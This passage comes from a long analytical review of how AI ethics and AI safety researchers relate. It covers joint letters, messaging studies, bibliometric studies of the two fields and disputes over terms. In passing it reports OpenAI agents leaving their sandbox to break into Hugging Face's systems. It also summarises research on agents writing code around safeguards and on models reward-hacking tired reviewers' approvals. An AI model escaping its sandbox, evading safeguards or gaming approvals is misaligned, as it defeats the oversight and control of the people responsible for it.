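Much of what is known about the ethicists' reactions comes from a few people. Reporters repeatedly interviewed Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker, who had all left Google after disputes with the company and had personal reasons to resent Hinton's silence. The joint statements represent a wider group, since 87 organisations wrote to Congress and the sixteen signatories work in many countries. But organisations choose positions that their members can accept, and many researchers who study biased credit scores have never given an interview about extinction. Surveying researchers who publish at FAccT would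 be a better way to learn their views than interviewing Gebru again.

### The four tests

The table applies the four tests for a bridging gesture: whether safety advocates consulted the researchers, gave them a say, changed their own demands, and kept the commitment once keeping it had a downside.

| Gesture | Consulted? | Gave a say? | Changed demands? | Kept at a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's list | None mentioned | None mentioned | Yes, on liability, data and oversight | In part |
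| Futerman's appeal | Spoke with Lazar | Proposed a coalition | Yes, in principle | Untested |
| Joint letter on licences | Encode Justice | Encode Justice, as co-author | Yes, on bias | Uncertain |
| UK summit | Too narrowly, for its critics | The government set the agenda | One roundtable in four | Untested |
| Superintelligence statement | None mentioned | Only to the public at large | Not on bias or pay | Untested |

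The charge of co-optation is weakest against the joint letter. Encode Justice, which co-wrote it, is a youth movement rather than a group of ethics researchers, but it wrote of its "unfinished efforts to mitigate existing harms" and could have refused to sign a text that left those harms out.

The last column is the weakest. The Center for AI Safety's political arm later made real sacrifices to fight for a form of liability when it sponsored California's SB 1047. But that bill was about catastrophes, so it would have done nothing for a woman denied a loan because of a biased model. The Future of Life Institute made fairness a condition of a licence in 2023, then left it out of its 2025 demand for a ban. It may have wanted a short text that as many people as possible could sign, but the joint letter would be better evidence of a lasting commitment if the institute had kept asking for tests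 of bias.

### Advice to talk about jobs and children

Safety advocates have also discussed present harms as a matter of tactics. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation, with two co-authors from Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, asked why years of warnings about extinction had not produced a lasting public movement. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they took these explanations from research on other subjects and had no direct evidence for them in the case of AI.

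They did test which messages people respond to. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered fifteen questions. For each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling reasons to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

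This method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages well, but it can't show how strong the winner is. Choosing a message is also much easier than going to a protest. Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction, and a single odd sentence about an AI therapist was enough to lower the average for mental health.

Warnings of extinction can persuade some audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard talk that included a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI developed unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Afterwards, 96 per cent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But people who attend a talk about extinction are unusual, as their initial estimate of 50 per cent suggests, and the survey did not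 measure whether they acted on their beliefs.

Other campaigners have taken up the advice. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the small crowds at AI safety protests with town meetings about data centres, some of which had to move outdoors to fit everyone. The post also says that Seismic's polling found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Seismic's polling, but describe that concern as steady at around 60 per cent. One of these figures must be wrong unless they come from different questions, so it is not clear that public concern has fallen.

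The findings are also awkward for ethics researchers. Messages about inequality did poorly, and bias was not among the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues say that stories of AI bias, like human extinction, may seem abstract to most people. A campaigner who followed their advice would talk about redundancies and chatbots that befriend lonely teenagers, but might say little about a welfare algorithm that treats black claimants unfairly. Ethicists who fear that safety advocates will take over their subject may find that the advocates adopt only its more popular parts.

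The paper's language will not reassure ethics researchers. Trippenbach and colleagues want public anger about everyday harms to create "policy demand" for safety tests, audits, liability and transparency, measures that could also help prevent a catastrophe. They write that the recent suicides of minors show "just how ripe the public is" for engagement, and that the idea of a chatbot leading a child to suicide "strikes an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". A bereaved parent who read this could easily feel used. An ethics researcher who remembers Hinton's interview may wonder whether the campaigners will move on when another theme scores higher.

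But people can raise a problem for strategic reasons and still be sincere about it. A union organiser who cares most about pensions may start with a broken staircase because everyone in the building complains about it, but she still wants it repaired. Ethics researchers choose their examples too. Bender and Hanna illustrated false matches with a man whom police arrested in front of his daughters, rather than with a table of error rates. Trippenbach and colleagues also published their reasoning publicly, which people who wanted to deceive parents would hardly have done. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* openly advises campaigners to start from values they share with their listeners.

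The two aims can diverge. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that a campaign about everyday harms could stall at shallow measures, such as an age limit for chatbots. But a mother who joined the campaign to keep a chatbot away from her son may want exactly that. The campaigners' hope for stricter laws on larger models doesn't harm her if they help her win the age limit and defend it afterwards. If they would give it up in exchange for such a law, they ought to tell her before she shares her son's story at their press conference.

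## Has AI safety research taken over the language and findings of AI ethics?

If AI safety research had taken over the language and findings of AI ethics, its papers should show traces of this in their topics and citations. Two teams recently examined thousands of papers from both fields, and both found that researchers mostly keep to their own field. This is evidence against the claim that one field has absorbed the other, but safety researchers who used the ethicists' ideas without acknowledging them would also appear to keep to their own field.

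### Early proposals to join the two agendas

Several of the early proposals to join the two agendas came from people who worked on long-term risks. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that they should make peace on the basis of their shared interest in AI. He thought it would be more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for intellectual reasons from people who develop it to benefit society.

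Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division a mistake and gave each side a reason to read the other's work. They argued that people who worry about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these could affect that future, and that people who study privacy or bias could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. Ó hÉigeartaigh was then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

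The two reasons differ in kind, because ethics researchers would gain some useful methods, while researchers who fear a distant catastrophe would gain some influence over it. A suspicious ethicist could conclude that the other researchers were interested in bias mainly as a starting point for work on catastrophe.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused much of the confusion. People who call an issue "long-term" may mean that it involves much more advanced AI, that its effects lie far in the future, that it is uncertain, or that its effects could be enormous. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

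Separating these meanings makes it easier to ask about the distant effects of present systems, which Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected. They asked whether the injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could make society irreversibly more unequal. If so, discrimination is a long-term problem even if nobody ever builds a superintelligent machine. Carina Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so at least one person there was interested in discrimination for reasons unrelated to runaway machines.

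Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, connected the ethicists' problems to extinction more directly. They described 29 directions for technical research, beginning with transparency and explainability, and asked how each might help humanity survive. They thought the AI of 2020 was too limited to threaten extinction, but it already raised problems of fairness, accountability and transparency. They classed these as "non-safety issues" that could become matters of existential safety as AI grew more powerful. They compared AI with human institutions, which can endanger the public when badly governed.

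It is plausible that work on AI's present harms also helps prevent extinction when that work improves accountability. A government that can't make a bank explain why its program refused a loan has little hope of making an AI company explain why its latest model is dangerous. The link is less plausible for fairness, since a less biased credit score doesn't obviously make human extinction less likely.

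Critch and Krueger call the overlap with present-day ethics "a feature, not a bug", because it could lead to collaboration. They say they left out many other social problems to keep the report focused, and that the omission is not a judgement of those problems' importance. They are open about their purpose and don't claim to speak for people who suffer discrimination. Still, a researcher who worked on fairness only because it might prevent extinction would have no reason to continue if the connection turned out to be false.

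Allies can sometimes leave such differences unresolved. The policy paper *Bridging the gap* recommends an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why.

### Four ways to treat the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to measure how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything that FAccT and AIES had published since 2018. Safety research has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

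Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly it addresses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns and methods together. They counted 3 and 4 as high, and the combinations of high and low on the two scores gave them four "modes". They left out 19 papers because they could not obtain the full text.

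| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score doesn't show that anyone refused. Somebody who measures bias in mortgage lending has little reason to discuss runaway machines.

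Among the remaining 163 papers, ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were about twice as likely to fall under coexistence or bridging. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

About 40 per cent of safety papers mention ethics at least once, compared with 25 per cent of ethics papers that mention safety, though most of these mentions are in passing. In both fields, about one in twenty of the papers that mention the other field engages in critical bridging. So safety researchers seem to do more bridging mainly because they mention ethics more often.

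"Radical confrontation" is a loaded name for some of what it covers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as an effort to discredit the other side, but one of their examples is an ordinary disagreement about facts, the argument that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does. A researcher who thinks another field is founded on a mistake can hardly build its concerns into her own work, yet the scoring groups her with people who merely insult that field.

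### Is talk of discrimination "rhetorical cover"?

Compartmentalised coexistence comes closest to the charge of appropriation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people in this mode may use the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods, priorities or commitments. They may also "rediscover" the other field's ideas without citing it. The warning applies to both fields, so an ethics researcher who mentioned extinction only to win a grant would be open to the same criticism.

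But we shouldn't read the figure of 72 as a count of papers that use ethics as cover. To score high on integration, a paper had to argue that the two fields' concerns are connected; mentioning bias in the introduction wasn't enough. It scored low on engagement if it didn't discuss the other field's positions. Some of these authors may be opportunists, but others may just have been more interested in a problem than in the people who already study it. We would have to read their papers to see whether the concern they borrowed from the other field affected their research.

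Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the risks that papers mention with the remedies they propose. Papers in the three rarer modes mentioned discrimination, exclusion or toxic language as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42 to 50 per cent, against 35 per cent), but offered methods for making AI fairer less often (18 to 25 per cent, against 30 per cent). Of the patterns in their data, this one best fits the ethicists' complaint, because we would expect it if people were citing discrimination for effect.

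The evidence is weak, however. The differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The figures also combine the two fields. Half of the 32 confrontational papers mentioned discrimination, but 26 of the 32 came from the ethics side.

A more mundane explanation is that people who write about the relation between two fields seldom offer technical methods of any kind. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust, for example against attackers who try to fool them, which is a popular subject in safety research. None of the bridging or confrontational papers did, but this doesn't suggest that their authors were only pretending to care about attacks.

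Some of the bridging papers count against the idea of rhetorical cover. Thirteen of the 38 from the safety side discussed public oversight, and some proposed audits under standards that the audited companies don't control. Only one of the 21 from the ethics side discussed public oversight, although seven of the confrontational ethics papers did. Ethics researchers have long worked on how to audit AI systems, so the safety researchers who wanted such audits had adopted one of the ethicists' remedies as well as their concerns.

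### How reliable are the counts?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's classifications by scoring the papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. This is a sensible way to catch human mistakes, but it makes the final figures poor evidence that people would reach the model's conclusions independently.

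They also checked every paper that the model had first put in one of the rarer modes, but only 100 of those it had called disengaged. So they were more likely to catch papers the model had wrongly called engaged than engaged papers it had missed.

The comparison of risks and remedies has a different weakness, because one of the two authors assigned its categories alone, from titles and abstracts, and may have missed fairness methods that appeared only in the body of a paper. They used another language model for the finding about public oversight, and nobody independently checked its output.

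Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who recommends that the two sides build bridges, is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as Carnegie Mellon University. Readers who remember how Google treated Gebru and Mitchell may find this relevant. The affiliation doesn't make the counts wrong, and others can check them using the data and code the authors have published.

Sorting papers by where they appeared also makes the fields harder to tell apart. Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper at AIES, so it counts as AI ethics, even though one of them worked for Bostrom's institute.

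### Who writes with whom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied collaboration among AI safety and ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then built a network linking researchers who had written a paper together. In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. A chain of five co-authors or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

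They also concluded that contact between the fields is fragile. The best-connected 1 per cent of researchers lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two, so a few departures could cut many people off from the other field. But when they shuffled the researchers' field labels, the top 1 per cent still lay on 53 per cent of the paths, and removing the best-connected people had much the same effect as with the real labels. The network seems to depend on a few well-connected people, whatever their field.

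The separation is also less complete than 83.1 per cent suggests. Of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the collection, 51 per cent used keywords from both fields.

Co-authorship is a poor measure of appropriation. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that it doesn't capture intellectual influence, and researchers who take an idea from another field don't usually co-author the paper with the people they took it from. If researchers in two fields study similar problems but rarely write together, one group may be ignoring the other, reinventing its ideas, or using them without asking.

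One test for a bridging gesture is who has a say. Co-authorship is some evidence of this, because a co-author can change the text or refuse to sign it. By this measure, ethics and safety researchers have had equally little say in each other's research.

### Whose word is "safety"?

Bristow and colleagues describe the objection that if safety researchers use the word "safety" only for the risk of extinction, they imply that discrimination is not a matter of safety for the people who suffer it. Their example is law enforcement. A man wrongly arrested because of a face-matching program is less safe than he was before it was installed. Critch and Krueger's phrase "non-safety issues" is open to this objection, although they claimed only that many such problems pose no immediate, direct risk to people's bodies or property.

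In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini would answer the objection by defining AI safety as the effort to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, whatever researchers now mean by the term. They reject both the tendency to focus on catastrophes from future systems and the increasingly popular view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. On their definition, work on bias, misinformation and privacy belongs to the same field as work on machines that escape human control, and people should judge each project on its merits.

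An ethics researcher might welcome this definition because it would make her eligible for a grant that a foundation advertises for "AI safety". Or she might dread it because it would help a safety organisation that has never studied discrimination present itself as an authority on the subject. Safety researchers may feel that they can't win, since critics can accuse them of belittling bias if they leave it out and of taking over the subject if they include it. They could avoid both accusations by including bias and giving the people who already study it some of the funding and a say in decisions.

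The choice of word can affect what governments do. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

Khlaaf and West's charge of "safety co-option" concerns the vocabulary of safety engineers, not that of AI ethicists. They want "safety" to regain its engineering meaning. Their best example is the "safety case", which to an engineer is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Somebody first has to decide what is acceptable. One industrial scale, for instance, allows a safety device of the highest grade to fail at most once in every ten thousand times it is needed. According to Khlaaf and West, Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses the safety case to decide what is acceptable. They also complain that AI laboratories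 promise to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or saying how small the chance of it has to be.

They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the word has come to mean probing a model for harmful output. Ethics researchers have adopted the term too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list red-teaming for health care among the remedies in ethics papers.

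Khlaaf and West accept that borrowing systematic safety thinking can improve tests of what AI models can do. But they object that people who hear "safety case" may assume that a model has met a standard it was never tested against. Companies therefore have good reason to use the term carefully or choose another one.

But the engineers' definition doesn't much help ethicists who want discrimination to count as a safety problem. It centres on human lives, the environment and critical assets, and a biased loan decision doesn't directly threaten any of these. Because the critical assets may be military, the definition may even allow a weapon to count as safe. Khlaaf and West write that tests of military technology should help prevent casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within the laws of war. Ethicists who want a broader definition would do better to draw on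 Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who don't want engineers to define AI safety.

Khlaaf and West also borrow a phrase from safety researchers. They end by warning that military AI brings "existential risks that are very real and present", by which they mean people dying in wars, not the end of humanity. The sixteen women and non-binary people who answered Geoffrey Hinton had used "existential" in a similar way. Neither group needed the safety researchers' permission to do so. If it is fair to redefine "existential risk" to draw attention to civilian deaths, it can't always be wrong to redefine a critic's word.

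The word "alignment" may do the ethicists more harm than "safety" does. Bristow and colleagues call it a euphemism when people apply it to biased decisions about jobs, credit or criminal records. If a hiring program rejects women and its makers call this a "misalignment", they make an injustice sound like a minor mechanical fault. The word also suggests that only two things need to line up, when the employer, the applicants and the courts may all want something different.

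In such cases safety researchers keep the ethicists' finding but replace their language. Calling discrimination "misalignment" presents a wrong that somebody may have to answer for in court as a fault that an engineer can fix. This can obscure the original idea even if the author cites the right papers. Bristow and colleagues don't say how often this happens.

### Borrowing, rediscovery or appropriation?

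Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that words about racial disparity, injustice and recourse, meaning a way to challenge a decision, appeared almost only in ethics papers. Safety papers rarely discussed involving the people AI affects, collecting data without consent, or using algorithms to manage workers. Taking over the ethicists' language should have made the two vocabularies more alike, so on these subjects it would be fairer to accuse safety researchers of neglect than of co-optation.

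The two fields overlap more on how to explain what a model does, how to test it and how to govern the companies that make it. They plausibly arrived at much of this independently, since both worked with machines that nobody fully understood and could see for themselves that this was a problem. Ethics researchers wanted explanations that would help a person challenge a decision, such as the refusal of a loan. Safety researchers wanted to monitor and control models, and developed techniques such as circuit analysis, which traces a model's behaviour to particular parts of its network. Ethics researchers have not widely adopted these techniques.

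Other cases are ordinary borrowing. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and several colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that report how well a model works for different groups of people. AI companies now publish longer "system cards", which also cover dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a weapon. OpenAI acknowledged model cards as an inspiration in its system card for GPT-4. Scholars generally hope that others will use their ideas, and these scholars got credit. They would have a better complaint if a company filled its card with tests for bioweapons and left out how the model performs for black women, because the company would then be using their format without its original purpose.

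Counting papers can't show how often appropriation happens. A critic who wants to prove it has to find out whether a particular paper's authors knew the ethicists' work, credited it, kept its meaning and used it in a way that helped the people it was about. Otherwise the critic may mistake an idea that two researchers had separately for one that was appropriated.

Careless borrowing can hurt the people whom the original research was meant to protect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic language had made models biased against marginalised groups. Earlier that year, "Stochastic Parrots" had warned of a similar problem: filtering out "bad words" would weaken the influence of websites built by and for gay and transgender people. A safety team that cited "Stochastic Parrots" only to show that language models produce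 abusive text, and missed its warning about filtering, could easily repeat the mistake when training its own model to avoid such text.

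## On what terms have ethics researchers worked with safety advocates?

Ethics researchers could prevent some careless borrowing by working with safety researchers directly. Some have done so, others will cooperate only on certain conditions, and others reject the whole idea of AI that safety advocates assume. Cooperation can require very little agreement. Two people may share a premise, such as that AI systems can escape their makers' control, or only a demand or an opponent.

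### Refusing the word "AI"

Emily Bender rejects even the vocabulary. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a February 2026 lecture on the humanities, she used "AI" to mean both the products sold under that name and the ideology that automating "intelligence" is possible and valuable (Bender, 2026). A person who fears superintelligence may doubt that automating intelligence would be valuable but has to believe that it is possible, and so already accepts half of the ideology as Bender defines it.

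She also warned her audience against making exceptions. Biologists have found protein-folding models useful, but she thinks calling them "AI" too makes it harder to criticise programs that produce synthetic text. She would therefore ask anyone who calls their work "AI" to explain why it isn't slop. She would presumably have the same problem with a joint statement on "AI risk", because signing it would mean endorsing a word she considers a marketing term.

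Bender's slides don't discuss extinction. She encouraged scholars to refuse AI in their teaching and research, since each refusal makes the next one easier, and to join others in objecting to data theft, exploited labour and environmental damage from data centres. One of her examples is OpenAI's boast that it consulted 260 physicians about ChatGPT Health, who annotated 600,000 of the model's outputs, or about 2,300 each. A safety advocate who wants to stop a new data centre could join Bender in opposing it at a town meeting, and Bender wouldn't have to believe anything about extinction.

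After the attack on Hugging Face, Timnit Gebru of DAIR and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute rejected the description of the models as "rogue". Despite the disagreement over that word, they and a policy adviser at the Future of Life Institute all wanted OpenAI held accountable for the attack.

Refusal has a drawback, however. Bender gave her audience questions to ask about any product, such as what goes into it, what comes out, how its makers treated the data workers, and who benefits if people assume the output is accurate. These are good questions about a program that screens job applicants, but they would have been less useful for finding out whether OpenAI's agents could leave their sandbox.

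### Safety on whose terms?

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) were willing to discuss safety. Lazar had co-written a sceptical reply to the extinction statement, and Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They observed that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on large models. Lazar and Nelson worried that the young field's research priorities were being set around too narrow a technical agenda.

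They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying the risks of an AI system as part of the social systems it belongs to. A sociotechnical researcher would ask how often a model gives a dangerous answer, as a purely technical researcher might, but also who sees the answer, whether that person has time to check it, and what happens to an employee who reports a problem.

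Lazar and Nelson claimed that only this approach can truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. "Only" is too strong, since a better sandbox alone might have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. But the staff on call also failed in that incident by advising against stopping the test after an alert. A safety researcher who studied only the model would have missed that failure.

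On these terms, an ethics researcher has to accept that advanced AI may be dangerous, but not that it is likely to kill everyone. A safety researcher has to give up more, because she must let other disciplines help decide which problems to study.

Even a broad definition of safety did not satisfy everyone. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety had to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Brian Chen was policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), he noted that many people applauded Harris for mentioning current harms, but he objected that her speech still based policy on "safe AI". His institute was open to some uses of the word "safety". Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical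 Approach* puts Lazar and Nelson's article first in a list of ten recommended readings and points out that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical approaches.

The day after Chen's essay appeared, Lazar helped open a two-day workshop at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes it as an attempt to get safety researchers talking to people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, although they may know things that researchers don't. The participants were still unsure what part these groups should play. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford suggested that companies would first have to be more open about how they develop a model, so that the public could see where it might usefully intervene. The participants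 came from industry and academia, so the workshop seems to have done little to include community groups.

Some of the people who had written about the divide later drafted a shared research programme, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). Its contributors include David Krueger, who had co-written the 2020 report on "existential safety"; Luke Thorburn, who had helped describe the stereotypes of the two camps; and Victoria Krakovna, whose listed affiliation is the Future of Life Institute. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that different priorities have caused conflict, but they find "significant overlap" between the groups because both want beneficial outcomes from AI. That premise is thin, since almost everyone wants such outcomes, but a researcher can accept it without giving any probability of extinction.

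Their agenda extends AI safety to include sociotechnical ideas, which is almost exactly what Lazar and Nelson had asked for. It would therefore be odd to call the extension itself appropriation, though a suspicious ethicist might. Whether the ethicists gained anything depends on who receives the grants and chooses the projects.

Safety researchers have also signed the ethicists' texts, so cooperation has not always happened on the safety side's terms. Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane signed a 2023 statement on AI harms and policy published by FAccT, the ethicists' own conference. So did Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on alignment at MIT, and David Manheim, who has written about existential risk.

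### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell, who in 2023 called it a privilege to worry about "something farther off", has since reached a conclusion close to that of many safety advocates. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI agents on five levels by how much control people give up to them. At the first level, the model's text has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the second, the model chooses between two branches of the program; at the third, it selects a tool and its settings; at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, beyond any limits its developers set in advance.

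Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the claims under fourteen values, such as equity, privacy and safety, and considered how the benefits and risks changed as agents became more autonomous. Sometimes both increased, since an agent that needs less guidance is more helpful to its user, but an employer may also use it to replace a worker. For privacy, security and safety, they thought greater autonomy mainly increased the risks.

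They reached this judgement by reasoning and did not count accidents at each level. They also found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy, which the companies selling agents would dispute. But their main point is hard to deny, because an agent with access to a bank account can empty it, and the danger grows if the agent can write code to get around a safeguard.

They do mention the scenarios that frighten safety researchers. One is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that destroys everything else in pursuit of its harmless goal of making paperclips. Another is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The argument doesn't depend on the paperclip maximiser, because a drained bank account or a missile launched by mistake is bad enough. A reader can therefore accept it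 while thinking that AI will never cause human extinction.

Mitchell agrees with safety advocates that losing control of AI is dangerous, and her demand partly overlaps with theirs. The pause letter concerned models more powerful than GPT-4, whereas she wants a rule against full autonomy. Such a rule would apply to a small, cheap agent if it could run code without restriction, and would allow a much larger model that couldn't. Mitchell and colleagues say that if somebody does build AGI, people should always keep some control over it.

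All four authors worked at Hugging Face, so the paper shows that ethics researchers and safety advocates agreed, but not that they worked together. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Mitchell has since become more doubtful about human control as a remedy. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skills that a supervisor needs. They add that a model trained on the approvals of tired users may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, whether or not they are good. They connect this with "reward hacking", safety researchers' term for a system earning a high score without doing what its makers wanted. Safety researchers would recognise this use of the term.

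### An association for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both fields in its name. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that later joined it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the founders incorporated a non-profit that November. doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark on the committee, along with Nelson and Kate Crawford. Crawford had warned in 2016 that misguided fears about AI could divert resources, so the association evidently did not restrict membership to people who fear extinction.

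The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Geoffrey Hinton and Mitchell both took part, less than two years after she had criticised his silence at Google. The association ended the conference with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry, according to *IASEAI '25* (2025), an account by a representative of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington safety group. The call included binding safety standards, which the association has no power to impose.

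Ethics researchers and safety advocates shared a broad aim and a place to meet, and some also helped run the association. The head of CDAC chairs the association's working group on transparency and the public's "right to know". Outside the association, Nelson and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman also joined Russell in signing a declaration on AI published by The Elders, a group of former political leaders.

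But the money comes from the safety side in particular. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) announced a grant of $1.95 million for general support in July 2026. The association can decide how to spend the money, and the grant doesn't prove that the institute controls anything. Still, an ethics researcher on the council may wonder what would happen to the budget if the association opposed one of the institute's campaigns.

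### What researchers say gets in the way

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 across both fields. Most participants came from the association's 2026 conference. The team mainly wanted to know why so little research on AI's harms involves human subjects, but they also asked about collaboration.

Bo and colleagues divided the 93 researchers by approach. Of these, 32 did mostly technical work, 26 sociotechnical work and 25 governance, while 10 studied normative questions, such as what a fair decision would be. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than the sociotechnical and governance researchers. Bo and colleagues see this as a sign that AI safety is the more isolated field. The inference is uncertain, because technical work isn't necessarily safety work. A computer scientist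 who removes bias from hiring software also does technical work, and 77 of the 93 said they worked in more than one area.

The interviews suggest that some obstacles are practical. A normative researcher had difficulty meeting experts on how people use AI. A sociotechnical researcher thought that social scientists should approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation. A governance researcher said of the association that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another interviewee thought that its attempts to bring people together "didn't quite work this year". These are individual opinions, but they match a complaint that ethics researchers have made for years.

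Money also affects which methods researchers use. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of people working with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Bo and colleagues add that funders often advertise for work on alignment, which discourages researchers who want to study people from writing a proposal. Even when a sociologist and an engineer agree, the sociologist may be unable to afford her half of a joint project.

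Disagreement about extinction seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate four scenarios, including biased decisions and human extinction. Participants considered both high risks but thought biased decisions were more imminent, and technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers gave similar risk ratings. However, the rating combined likelihood with severity, so a person could give extinction a high score while thinking it very unlikely. People who go to a conference on "safe and ethical AI" are also unusually willing to take both subjects seriously, and someone who shares Bender's view of the word "AI" probably would not have attended.

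Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", which means including human subjects superficially so that a study looks better founded than it is. Even in a well-designed study, a worker who answers questions about surveillance provides evidence but has no say in what anyone does with it, and that limit matters to ethics researchers.

### A common opponent

The broadest cooperation came when Congress threatened laws that both camps wanted. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter dated 19 May, objected on behalf of civil rights and consumer groups. More than 140 groups signed it, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation. They complained that Congress had left people exposed to discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks".

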